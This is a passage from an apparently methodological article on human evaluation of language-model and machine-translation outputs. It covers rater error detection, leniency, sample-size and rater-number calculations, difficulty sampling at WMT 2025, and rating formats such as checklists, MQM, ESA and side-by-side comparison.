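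The original scores put seven of the eight systems in a single group. The in-house scores separated the systems into six groups, although the gap between the best and worst systems grew only from 12.3 to 12.8 points. The in-house raters therefore told the systems apart mainly because their scores were more consistent from segment to segment. There were still six groups when three in-house raters scored every output instead of one.

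Popov and colleagues also measured how far the marked passages overlapped. The translators' marks covered 90% of the passages that the original raters had marked, while the original raters' marks covered only 21% of the translators'. Two automatic error detectors covered more of the translators' passages, at 33% and 44%. However, the calculation counts coverage as 100% for any output with no marks to cover. The original raters averaged only 0.65 errors per output, so they must have marked nothing in many outputs. If they marked nothing in 70% of outputs, 67% coverage on the rest would produce the 90% figure.

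The comparison does not isolate the effect of time, because the panels were made up of different people with different training. The in-house raters also saw all eight translations of a segment together and had examples of typical Russian errors, and both may have helped them. The 34-second figure comes from the earlier test in *Error Span Annotation*, not from these ratings. Kocmi and colleagues report an average of 23 seconds for English to Russian, so the difference in time was probably larger.

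There is also a conflict of interest, because five of the six authors work for Yandex, whose translation system was among the eight. Yandex's system gained little from the new scores, ranking fifth with the original raters, fourth with the in-house raters and fifth with the translators. Two of the original evaluation's authors worked for Dubformer.

Nobody established which marks were correct, which is a more basic limitation. The translators marked about twice as many problems of form, such as awkward phrasing, as problems of meaning, and people often disagree about what sounds natural. In the in-house panel, two raters' marks for the same output overlapped by 59%. But doubtful marks could explain only part of the difference. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, reviewers deleted at most about a quarter of a colleague's marks. If the same share of the translators' marks were wrong, the translators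 would still have found 3.5 errors per output, more than five times the original figure.

The original raters therefore almost certainly missed many errors in these translations, even though they had passed the check with random text. It is unknown how far this applies to other languages or to outputs other than translations. Machine translation is already strong in Russian, and Popov and colleagues chose the best systems, so the remaining errors were probably subtle.

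### How confident wording hides errors

Raters find errors less often when the text sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowd workers, who could not see these instructions, marked the errors in the outputs. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones.

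Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment, the researchers mixed in answers to a different prompt, and crowd workers recruited in a similar way rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The workers also reported more factual errors in these answers, even though whether a statement is true does not depend on the prompt. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced which errors they thought it contained.

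Cautious wording may also cause false alarms. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs with no instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in the correction formula may therefore depend on style. Suppose two models each make an error in 12.5% of outputs, and raters catch 40% of the cautious model's errors and 20% of the confident model's. The raters would flag 5% of the cautious model's outputs and 2.5% of the confident model's, so the confident model would appear to make half as many errors. To correct for this, the evaluator has to plant errors in outputs from both models and calculate a separate detection rate for each.

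The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers knew what they expected to find and used their own judgments as the reference. Telling a model to sound cautious also changed the content of its answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models are also several years old, and current models make fewer obvious mistakes.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests how raters miss such errors. People who evaluated fluent, well-structured answers tended to fill in gaps themselves, explain away contradictions and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration. They also skimmed or looked for keywords instead of checking the reasoning. The study did not include a controlled comparison of confident and cautious wording, so it is better evidence of why the effect occurs than of how large it is.

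A cleaner test would plant the same error in two versions of an output that differ only in how confident they sound, then give each version to different raters. Before planting the error, an evaluator could check that the versions differ in tone by using the procedure in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of claims when they rewrite them. Its 129 participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a model's version of the same claim and judged which sounded more confident.

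### Whether a high average is a sign of inaccuracy

Research on job appraisal gives a strong reason to run these checks rather than treat a high average as evidence that the raters were careless. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), a meta-analysis by Murphy and Balzer of 10 studies with 1,096 participants, compared leniency, halo effects and the use of only part of the scale with four direct measures of accuracy. The average correlation was 0.05, and even the 90th percentile of the correlations, after statistical corrections, was 0.11. Murphy and Balzer advised against using such habits as indirect signs of inaccuracy.

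Part of the explanation is how researchers defined leniency. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found inconsistent definitions and measures of rating errors. If researchers count any average well above the middle of the scale as lenient, they will label a rater lenient even for correctly giving high scores to good workers.

The correlation between raters' average scores and their inaccuracy can also be near zero when leniency does cause errors. Suppose a set of outputs deserves an average of 4.0 and three raters average 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. The first and last raters are equally inaccurate, so the correlation is zero even though the last rater is half a point too generous.

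The four accuracy measures in the meta-analysis come from the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who distinguished accuracy in the overall level of scores from accuracy in the differences between people and between criteria. A rater who adds half a point to every score gets the level wrong but all the differences right. That error matters mainly when people use the scores to check whether a model meets a minimum standard.

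Wind's essay data support the meta-analysis less strongly than they appear to. Raters' accuracy had a correlation of −0.13 with their average scores and 0.94 with their agreement with other raters. However, the accuracy measure in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings* reflects how often raters were right or wrong on the same essays as their colleagues. Two raters who give an essay the same score must both be right or both be wrong, so this measure will nearly always rise with agreement. Rater 19 was the most accurate of the 20 by this measure, but the least accurate by a more direct estimate of how often raters matched the committee.

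On the direct estimate, accuracy again had no significant correlation with severity. But the raters' averages all lay between 2.52 and 2.86 on a four-point scale, too narrow a range of leniency for a strong test. Accuracy had a strong negative correlation (−0.74) with outfit, which measures how erratic a rater's scores are. Outfit may therefore help to identify inaccurate raters when scores are well spread, as they were for these essays. Near a ceiling, however, a high outfit can just as easily come from the only rater who notices errors.

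A low average score is also not a reliable sign that a rater noticed errors. In Borman's 1979 experiment, training reduced halo effects but did not make ratings more accurate. Similarly, raters who learn to avoid high scores may become harsher without noticing more mistakes. In the Russian re-rating, the professional translators marked 40% more errors than the in-house raters, yet scored the eight systems 5 to 11 points higher.

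## Deciding how many outputs and raters are needed

Whether twenty outputs and three raters are enough depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The number of outputs limits how rare a failure the evaluation can rule out, while each output's score can only be as reliable as the number of raters allows. Both numbers affect the precision of a system's average score and of a comparison between two systems.

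### Ruling out rare failures

If a system fails in a share p of its outputs, the chance that n independent outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

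Dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives nearly the same answers. A set of 20 outputs with no failures is therefore compatible with a system that fails about one time in seven. One failure in 299 outputs raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, and an evaluator who expects to see one failure needs 473 outputs to keep the bound at 1%.

These figures assume that raters notice every failure. If they catch only 40% of planted errors, the bound on the failure rate after 20 apparently clean outputs rises from 13.9% to 35% (13.9% ÷ 0.40), and a bound of 1% takes 748 outputs instead of 299. The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample.

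A failure rate can be imprecise even with a few hundred outputs. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots the same 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease, once each. Five clinicians scored all 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. A majority of the clinicians judged 30 answers potentially unsafe. ChatGPT had the fewest, with three of its 42 answers, and ByteDance's Doubao had the most, with seven.

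ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers was 7.1% (exact 95% confidence interval 1.5% to 19.5%), and Doubao's was 16.7% (7.0% to 31.4%). The intervals are wide because there were only 42 questions, so the clinicians' close agreement about which answers were unsafe (kappa 0.854) does not narrow them. Yu and colleagues chose that number to cover eight topics and keep the scoring manageable, rather than basing it on a power calculation.

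### How many raters each output needs

Sometimes the purpose is to tell individual outputs apart, for example to decide which answers a clinic can put on its website. The reliability of the panel's average score then matters most. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts it from the reliability of one rater, r, and the number of raters, k:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The kidney study reports the ICC both for one rater and for the average of five, so we can use it to check the formula. For accuracy, the one-rater ICC was 0.647, and the formula gives (5 × 0.647) ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.647), or 0.902. For empathy, the one-rater ICC was 0.552, and the formula gives 0.860. Both results necessarily match the published five-rater figures because both versions of the ICC are calculated from the same variances.

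Turning the formula around gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

Yu and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 as acceptable. Two raters would have been enough to reach it for accuracy, and three for empathy. The spine surgeons had a one-rater ICC of 0.04, which rises to only 0.20 with a panel of six. Reaching 0.75 would take 72 surgeons, which is impractical for scoring 20 answers. It would be better to write a clearer scoring guide or choose answers that differ more in quality.

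Each additional rater adds less reliability than the one before. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive in which about 80 trained raters had scored recordings of people speaking English as a second language. The average of all 80 fluency scores had a reliability of 0.979, which implies 0.371 for one rater. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives 0.75 for five raters, 0.86 for ten and 0.92 for twenty. The average correlation between pairs of raters, measured directly, was 0.393, so the formula's estimate for one rater is about right.

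The formula assumes that new raters resemble the existing ones and make independent errors. It gives no credit for expertise.

### The precision of a system's average

An ICC describes how well scores separate outputs, but not how close a system's average is to the average that other raters and outputs would have produced. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, can be used to estimate this. The evaluator first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, then uses those estimates to predict how precise untried designs would be.

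Suppose that k raters each score the same n outputs from one system. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed average and the one that a very large evaluation would give, is

standard error = √(Vₒ ÷ n + Vᵣ ÷ k + Vₑ ÷ nk)

where Vₒ is the variance between outputs, Vᵣ is the variance in leniency between raters, and Vₑ is everything else. With variances of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, the results are as follows:

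| Outputs | Raters | Ratings to collect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 12 | 240 | 0.12 |

Scoring 200 outputs instead of 20 barely improves the estimate, because the three raters' leniency affects all the scores in the same way. With three raters, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.10 ÷ 3), or 0.18, however many outputs they score. Adding nine raters costs less than half as much as adding 180 outputs and reduces the error far more. Adding outputs would reduce the error more if raters hardly differed in leniency and outputs varied a great deal, so the evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate the variances.

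A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how much raters vary in severity. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses simulated scores from language models acting as raters, reports a severity variance of 0.077 estimated from three models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore also notes that the theory treats scores as ordinary numbers, and advises checking the results against an ordinal model when many scores are at the ceiling.

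The tutorial also compares ways of collecting more scores. Having one model score each text five times with the same instructions raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78. Four scores from two models, each using two versions of the instructions, raised it to 0.88. Human raters are likely to show a similar pattern, since repeated scores from one rater average out momentary lapses but not lasting habits.

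However large the panel, the standard error does not cover leniency that all the raters share.

### Thirty experts and one patient

With only one output, the term Vₒ ÷ n does not shrink, however many raters there are. In *CDTD-Agent*, for example, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system they had built that looks up textbooks, guidelines and past cases before recommending treatment for diabetes. Thirty senior clinicians scored its recommendation for one patient on eight criteria, along with recommendations from three general-purpose chatbots and two doctors. Each system produced a single output.

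For treatment with Western medicine, the new system averaged 4.07 out of 5, and the chatbots averaged between 1.37 and 1.60. The system led Doubao by 2.70 points (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.05). The ICC for this criterion was 0.771 for one rater and 0.990 for the average of all 30. Even for diagnosis, where the ICC for one rater was only 0.045, the ICC for the average of all 30 was 0.585.

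These figures are impressive, but they all describe six fixed texts about one patient. The confidence interval indicates how much the lead might change if 30 other experts read the same texts, but not how much it might change with another patient or with new answers from the same chatbots. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts added ratings rather than independent cases or model outputs.

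With the example variances, the standard error of a system's average is 0.34 with 30 raters and one case, and would still be 0.32 with an unlimited number of raters. If three raters scored ten cases each, there would still be 30 ratings, but the standard error would be 0.23. The study is strong evidence that the experts considered the chatbots' treatment advice for this patient poor, but very weak evidence about how the systems compare in general.

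### Comparing two systems

The difference between two systems' average ratings can be more precise than either average, because overall leniency cancels when the same raters score both systems. If a rater scores everything half a point too high, two systems that deserve 4.0 and 3.7 receive 4.5 and 4.2, and the difference is still 0.3. A rater's bias toward one system does not cancel. If the rater instead adds 0.3 points only to the first system's outputs, perhaps because they like its style, the difference doubles to 0.6.

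The standard error of the difference is then

√(2 × (Vₗ ÷ k + Vₒ ÷ n + Vₑ ÷ nk))

where Vₗ is the variance of the raters' leanings toward particular systems. Suppose that the rater variance of 0.10 consists of 0.08 for overall leniency and 0.02 for such leanings.

| Raters | Outputs per system | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A different three for each system | 20 | 0.29 |
| The same three for both | 20 | 0.18 |
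| The same three for both | 200 | 0.12 |
| The same twelve for both | 20 | 0.13 |

Using the same raters for both systems adds no expense and removes more than a third of the error. Rating more outputs now helps considerably, but with three raters the standard error can't fall below 0.115, because each rater still leans toward one system or the other. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for evaluations in which language models do the scoring. The error from judges' leanings shrinks only with more judges, not more test questions, and even more judges won't help if they all lean the same way.

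Leniency also stops cancelling near the top of the scale, where generous scores for both systems run into the maximum. Systems X and Y from the earlier threshold model show what a ceiling costs a comparison. With the same lead in quality, X receives 97.7% fives against Y's 93.3% on easy prompts, and 69.1% against 50.0% on harder ones. A common planning standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance that a test at the 5% level will detect a real difference of the expected size. For two shares, p₁ and p₂, and a two-sided test, each system needs about

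n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal curve. This comes to about 340 outputs per system on the easy prompts and about 100 on the harder ones. With 20 outputs per system, the test would detect X's advantage on the harder prompts only about a quarter of the time.

The calculation treats each output as independent and counts one judgment per output, so three raters' scores for 34 outputs are not equivalent to scores for 102 outputs. If both systems answer the same prompts, a test that compares their answers prompt by prompt can often use fewer outputs, because it removes differences in prompt difficulty.

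### Showing that two systems are equally good

Researchers who run small evaluations often find no significant difference between systems and conclude that they perform equally well. In the kidney study, the share of safe answers ranged from 83.3% to 92.9% across the six chatbots, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.726). But the same clinicians' accuracy scores for the same answers differed clearly, with medians from 3.60 to 4.80. Forty-two questions were enough to detect large differences on a five-point scale, but not differences in the rate of an uncommon failure.

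In Yu and colleagues' study, ChatGPT scored 9.5 percentage points higher than Doubao on safety. If their answers are treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from 2 points in Doubao's favor to 21 points in ChatGPT's. A study would need nearly 180 questions to detect a true gap of 9.5 points with 80% power. Yu and colleagues rightly warn that their result does not establish equivalence.

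In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least a set margin, rather than that they don't differ. Before collecting any ratings, the evaluator sets this margin at the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the systems equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 5 points, ChatGPT and Doubao clearly fail the test.

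Showing that two systems are equivalent takes many outputs. If both give safe answers exactly 90% of the time, showing that their rates are within 5 points of each other takes about 620 outputs per system for 80% power. A margin of 10 points takes about 155. A buyer who wants to switch to a cheaper model may only need to show that it is not much worse. This is called non-inferiority, and it requires ruling out a difference in only one direction. The single-patient diabetes study showed neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. Its system's scores for Western treatment did not differ significantly from the two doctors' scores, but Zhang and colleagues caution against reading this as equivalence.

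A ceiling makes equivalence misleadingly easy to show. On the easy prompts, X and Y differ by 4.4 points, so with enough outputs they would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. On the harder prompts, they differ by 19 points and would fail. Researchers therefore have to state which prompts the margin covers, and those prompts should resemble the ones the system will receive in use.

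### Dividing a budget between outputs and raters

An evaluator with a budget for 600 ratings could collect one for each of 600 outputs or six for each of 100. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a related problem, in which two systems sort items into two categories and people supply the correct labels. They proved that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find the better system.

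For example, if people label items correctly 80% of the time, wrong labels shrink the better system's apparent lead to 60% of its true size. Taking the majority of three labels per item raises accuracy to 89.6% and the apparent lead to 79% of its true size, an improvement by a factor of 1.32. Spending the same money on labelling three times as many items once each is better, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including label errors that systematically favour the worse system and items that are expensive to produce. The second exception matters in medicine, where writing a realistic case may cost more than having another doctor read the answer.

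Experiments on emotion labelling support the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a fixed number of labels over many items with concentrating them on a few. Spreading them was better at all 15 budget levels tested, and significantly better at 14. A second extra label on the same item improved predictions of the panel's view only about a third as much as the first.

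Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of related work, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more than ten raters per item in many cases.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that the best number of ratings per item depended on the metric. It simulated comparisons of two systems based on five real collections of ratings, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. For measuring how often a system matched the majority answer, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five collections. For measuring how closely a system reproduced the full spread of people's answers, the best number ranged from 40 to 240. For conversations rated for safety, the first metric needed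 1,000 ratings at one per conversation, and the second needed 500 ratings at 80 per conversation.

More raters per output are therefore worthwhile when the evaluator also wants to measure disagreement, such as whether a reply offends some groups of readers. For an average accuracy score, it is usually better to add outputs than raters. All these studies compare systems' answers with people's answers, whereas in an ordinary evaluation people score the outputs directly, so the exact numbers do not apply there. The simulations also have not been tested against newly collected ratings.

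An evaluation with one rating per output can still use many raters. With the example variances, 60 ratings from three people who each score the same 20 outputs give a standard error of 0.21. If 60 people each scored a different output, the standard error would be √(0.50 ÷ 60), or 0.09, because every source of variation would average out over 60 draws. Recruiting that many raters is realistic for crowd workers but hardly for kidney specialists, and without shared outputs nobody can estimate how lenient each person was.

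The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated the ratings of each item as unrelated to the ratings of every other item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for the fact that the same people rate many items. In a dataset where each group of raters judged a batch of 20 social media comments, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500. For the other seven metrics, it rose between twofold and fivefold. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating therefore tends to find significant differences too easily.

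### Sampling several outputs for the same prompt

An evaluator can also collect more outputs from the same prompts by giving the model each prompt several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the random error in a test result into error from the choice of questions and error from variation in the model's answers. When two models answer the same questions, the error from varying answers is typically larger, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison much more sensitive.

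*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a different recommendation for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in its estimate, so it recommends adding questions first and then different wordings of the instructions. The two findings are compatible because comparing two models on the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty, which doesn't happen when estimating one model's score.

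Computers score both kinds of test, so an extra answer takes little work to score. When people do the scoring, another answer to the same prompt takes them as long to score as an answer to a new prompt. Suppose that the output variance of 0.10 consists of 0.04 between prompts and 0.06 between answers to the same prompt. With one answer to each of 20 prompts, this variance contributes 0.005 to the squared standard error. Three answers to each prompt reduce the contribution to 0.003, but one answer to each of 60 prompts reduces it to 0.0017. New prompts are therefore better whenever they are reasonably easy to obtain.

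Collecting several answers to each prompt is worth the raters' time when good prompts are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know whether a patient who asks twice will get the same advice. It is a poor way to rule out rare failures. If the model's failures depend entirely on the prompt, 15 answers to each of 20 prompts amount to only 20 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, compared with 1% for 300 independent outputs.

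## Choosing test questions and rating formats that separate good outputs

Harder prompts can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. A test needed about 340 outputs per system to reliably detect System X's lead over System Y on easy prompts, but only about 100 on harder ones. The evaluator has to find the harder prompts before anyone rates the answers, then choose a rating format that lets raters record the differences they see.

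### Finding difficult prompts

Translation researchers find hard texts through difficulty sampling:

1. The evaluator collects many more source texts than the test needs.
2. A model reads each text, without any translation, and predicts the score that people would give a translation of it.
3. The evaluator keeps the texts with the lowest predicted scores.
4. People read the selected texts and remove any that are garbled.

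The model in step 2 is trained on texts from past evaluations and the scores raters gave to translations of those texts. It isn't given the translations, so it can only learn which features of a text tend to go with low scores. One such model, described in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, placed "City get a nice easy draw at home" among the hardest English texts and the single word "Washington" among the easiest. A translator has to recognise that the first is about football.

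The predictions are rough. On the WMT 2024 ratings, their rank correlation with actual scores averaged 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Text length alone reached 0.12, and two language models asked to judge difficulty reached 0.10 at best. No single ranking of the texts could have scored much above 0.22, because which texts are difficult depends on the system and the target language. Even so, the texts the trained model selected had clearly lower human scores than randomly selected texts, while selecting by length hardly helped.

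Difficulty sampling favours long texts, which take raters more time. It did not favour texts with many errors in the 2024 data, but people had already vetted those texts, so raw material still needs the manual check in step 4. The selection may also be unfair, because the model's predictions matched one commercial system's weak points more closely than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the test could be harder on the first system. This bias is worse if an evaluator picks prompts on which one of the competing systems has already failed.

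### What happened at WMT 2025

The organisers of the 2025 conference used difficulty sampling for news, social media and speech (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The model scored each paragraph, and the organisers averaged the scores for each document. For speech, they started with about 2,700 online videos per language. Sampling removed 90% of these, and people then rejected about two thirds of the rest. Literary texts were too scarce to sample by difficulty.

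After the systems had translated everything, the organisers made a second selection and had raters score only the half of the material on which the translations differed most. This doesn't require predicting quality, and it avoids collecting ratings on texts that every system translates in nearly the same words.

Scores still reached the top of the scale, but less often. For most segments, at least one system produced a translation that scored between 90 and 100. However, the top system in each language often fell short of 90, whereas in 2024 it had almost always reached it. Average scores for the best translator in each language, human or machine, show how much the type of text mattered:

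| English into | Literary (no difficulty sampling) | Speech | Social media | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 98.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Czech | 96.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 |
| Estonian | 96.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Maasai | 17.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 |

The organisers selected all the texts for difficulty except the literary ones, which scored highest in 11 of the 12 language pairs from English that raters scored from 0 to 100. This selection probably explains part of the difference. Other reasons are that the literary material was two chapters of one amateur story and that the speech transcripts contained recognition errors. Raters who look for errors may also give full marks to a correct translation that loses the author's style.

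The ceiling remained in eight of the 14 language pairs that raters scored from 0 to 100, where the best translator still averaged more than 90. The same English texts had the opposite problem in Maasai, where scores were so low that they left little room to separate weak systems. Whether a set of prompts is hard or easy therefore depends on the system and the task, and a small pilot is the best way to find out.

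### The same system on two test sets

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the systems change too. Cohere's ratings of a single system on the 2024 and 2026 test sets avoid this problem. *North Small Translate* gives the share of segments in which raters marked at least one major error:

| Language | WMT 2024 | WMT 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% | +20.7 |
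| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% | +15.2 |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% | +14.3 |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% | +14.2 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% | +10.9 |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% | +6.3 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% | +3.7 |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% | −0.4 |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% | −10.6 |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% | +8.2 |

The newer texts were harder on average, but the Korean ones came out easier by more than ten points and the Italian results were almost unchanged. The two rounds used different raters, took place in different months and included different competing systems. The Korean reversal could reflect either a more lenient group of raters in 2026 or texts that really were easier for this system.

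Segment length also matters, because a longer segment is more likely to contain an error. If major errors occurred at the same rate per word, segments 60% longer would be enough to raise the share with a major error from 15.8% to 24.0%. An evaluator who compares test sets this way should therefore also report errors per hundred words.

### Whether hard prompts misrepresent ordinary use

The average score on a test made up of unusually hard prompts is a poor guide to how a system performs in ordinary use. If 90% of a clinic's questions are like the easy prompts in the earlier example and 10% are like the harder ones, X would earn fives on 94.8% of them and Y on 89.0%. On a test with only hard prompts, the figures would be 69.1% and 50.0%, which would badly understate the quality of the answers patients usually receive.

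A representative set of prompts supports claims about typical quality, while a hard set supports claims about which system is better. An evaluator can do both by rating 100 easy and 100 hard outputs from each system, reporting the two sets separately, and estimating typical quality by weighting the easy results at 90% and the hard results at 10%. In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 200 representative outputs, and the 100 hard outputs are enough to detect X's lead. To set the weights, the evaluator needs to know how common each kind of question is.

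A system that leads on hard prompts might not lead on easy ones. For example, it may handle complicated cases well but give long, confusing answers to simple questions. If the systems rank differently on the hard and easy sets, the evaluator should report the difference rather than combine the results.

### Scales with described levels

The simplest change to a rating format is to explain in words what each score means. Error span annotation (ESA), the format that WMT used in 2024, originally gave raters short descriptions at 0, 33, 66 and 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced these with five described bands and limited scores to multiples of five. For example, 65 to 80 means the translation has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading, and 85 to 100 means it is complete and natural and needs little or no proofreading.

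Professional translators tried both versions on English-to-Japanese translations. With the new descriptions, two translators' scores for the same segment differed by 13.4 points on average instead of 15.9. They marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8 and took 11% longer. The descriptions came with a new tutorial and colour coding, which may account for some of the gain. The paper also claims that the ranking of systems became more stable, but its stability figures are almost identical (0.964 before and 0.962 after).

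Describing each level does not remove a ceiling effect if the top level is too broad. The band from 85 to 100 has one description and only four permitted scores, so two very good translations can receive the same score. The evaluator should put the finest distinctions where most outputs fall. For medical answers, a 5 could mean that a specialist would send the answer unchanged, and a 6 could mean that it is better than what the specialist would usually write. Raters can still be lenient when deciding whether an answer fits a description, so the evaluator should test the new levels with anchor outputs.

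### Checklists of specific requirements

To make a checklist, an expert lists what a good answer to each prompt must contain. If a patient asks about a missed tablet, one requirement might be a warning against taking a double dose. Raters mark each requirement as met or not, and the output's score is the share it meets. This leaves less room for leniency than a general score for accuracy, because a rater can give credit only by claiming that a specific warning is present.

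Most of the effort goes into writing the checklists, since every prompt needs its own. The same checklist works for every system that answers the prompt, so the effort per system falls as the number of systems grows.

Checklists can have ceilings too. If every output meets the same seven of ten requirements, scores lie between 70% and 100%, and only the other three requirements separate the outputs. A requirement that *m* of *n* outputs meet separates *m*(*n* − *m*) pairs of outputs. With 20 outputs, a requirement that half of them meet separates 100 of the 190 pairs, one that 19 meet separates 19, and one that all 20 meet separates none. If the goal is to compare outputs, the evaluator can pilot the list and replace the requirements that every output meets. A check of minimum standards should keep those requirements, because they may be the most important ones.

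A bigger danger is that a checklist can miss errors nobody anticipated. For example, an answer can include every required point and also recommend a harmful drug. A checklist therefore needs a general question about false or dangerous statements, but raters may again miss errors when they answer it.

### Error annotation

In error annotation, raters mark each mistake before the output receives a score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights the faulty words, labels the error as minor or major, and chooses a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. A formula then adds up penalties for the errors. Error Span Annotation (ESA) uses no categories or formula. Instead, the rater marks the errors and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

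MQM and ESA can score the same output differently. If MQM deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error, a translation with one major error would score slightly worse than one with four minor errors. An ESA rater might consider the first translation much worse, or might think its single error unimportant in context. MQM's weights are explicit and the same for everyone, while ESA scores depend on the rater's judgment and can be inflated by leniency.

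Both methods are slow. At WMT 2025, average ESA times ranged from 23 to 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language. Kocmi and colleagues reported that neither slower work nor marking more errors was associated with better agreement. For the two language pairs that used MQM, the organisers cut texts to at most 12 sentences to prevent fatigue.

Error annotation is most useful for learning what goes wrong, but it separates outputs only if they contain errors that raters find. The English-to-Ukrainian raters marked an average of 1.1 errors per segment. If errors were spread at random, a third of segments would have had none, and the marks could not rank those segments against each other. Raters also miss errors, as the English-to-Russian re-rating showed, and may mark a mistake in one translation but overlook the same mistake in another.

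### Side-by-side comparison

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and chooses the better one. This helps near a ceiling because a rater who would give both outputs the top score of 5 can still say that one is better. The rater's overall leniency also cancels out, as it does when the same raters score both systems.

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. Professional translators rated news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two translations side by side, and a choice between two translations, with "about the same" as an option. For each language pair, the researchers selected five pairs of systems with no clear difference on an automatic measure. The same three translators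 rated each text in all three formats.

| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked at the same place, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Shared errors marked at the same place, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Tied segments, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
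| Tied segments, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| System pairs separated at the 5% level | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was higher in the side-by-side formats but still low.

Consistency improved much more. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately often marked it in only one. The error then counted against only one of them, which probably explains why MQM on single translations produced so few ties. Consistency also rose for systems that the translators never saw together, to 46.9% for Chinese to English and 63.5% for English to German, so seeing pairs may have taught them to apply one standard.

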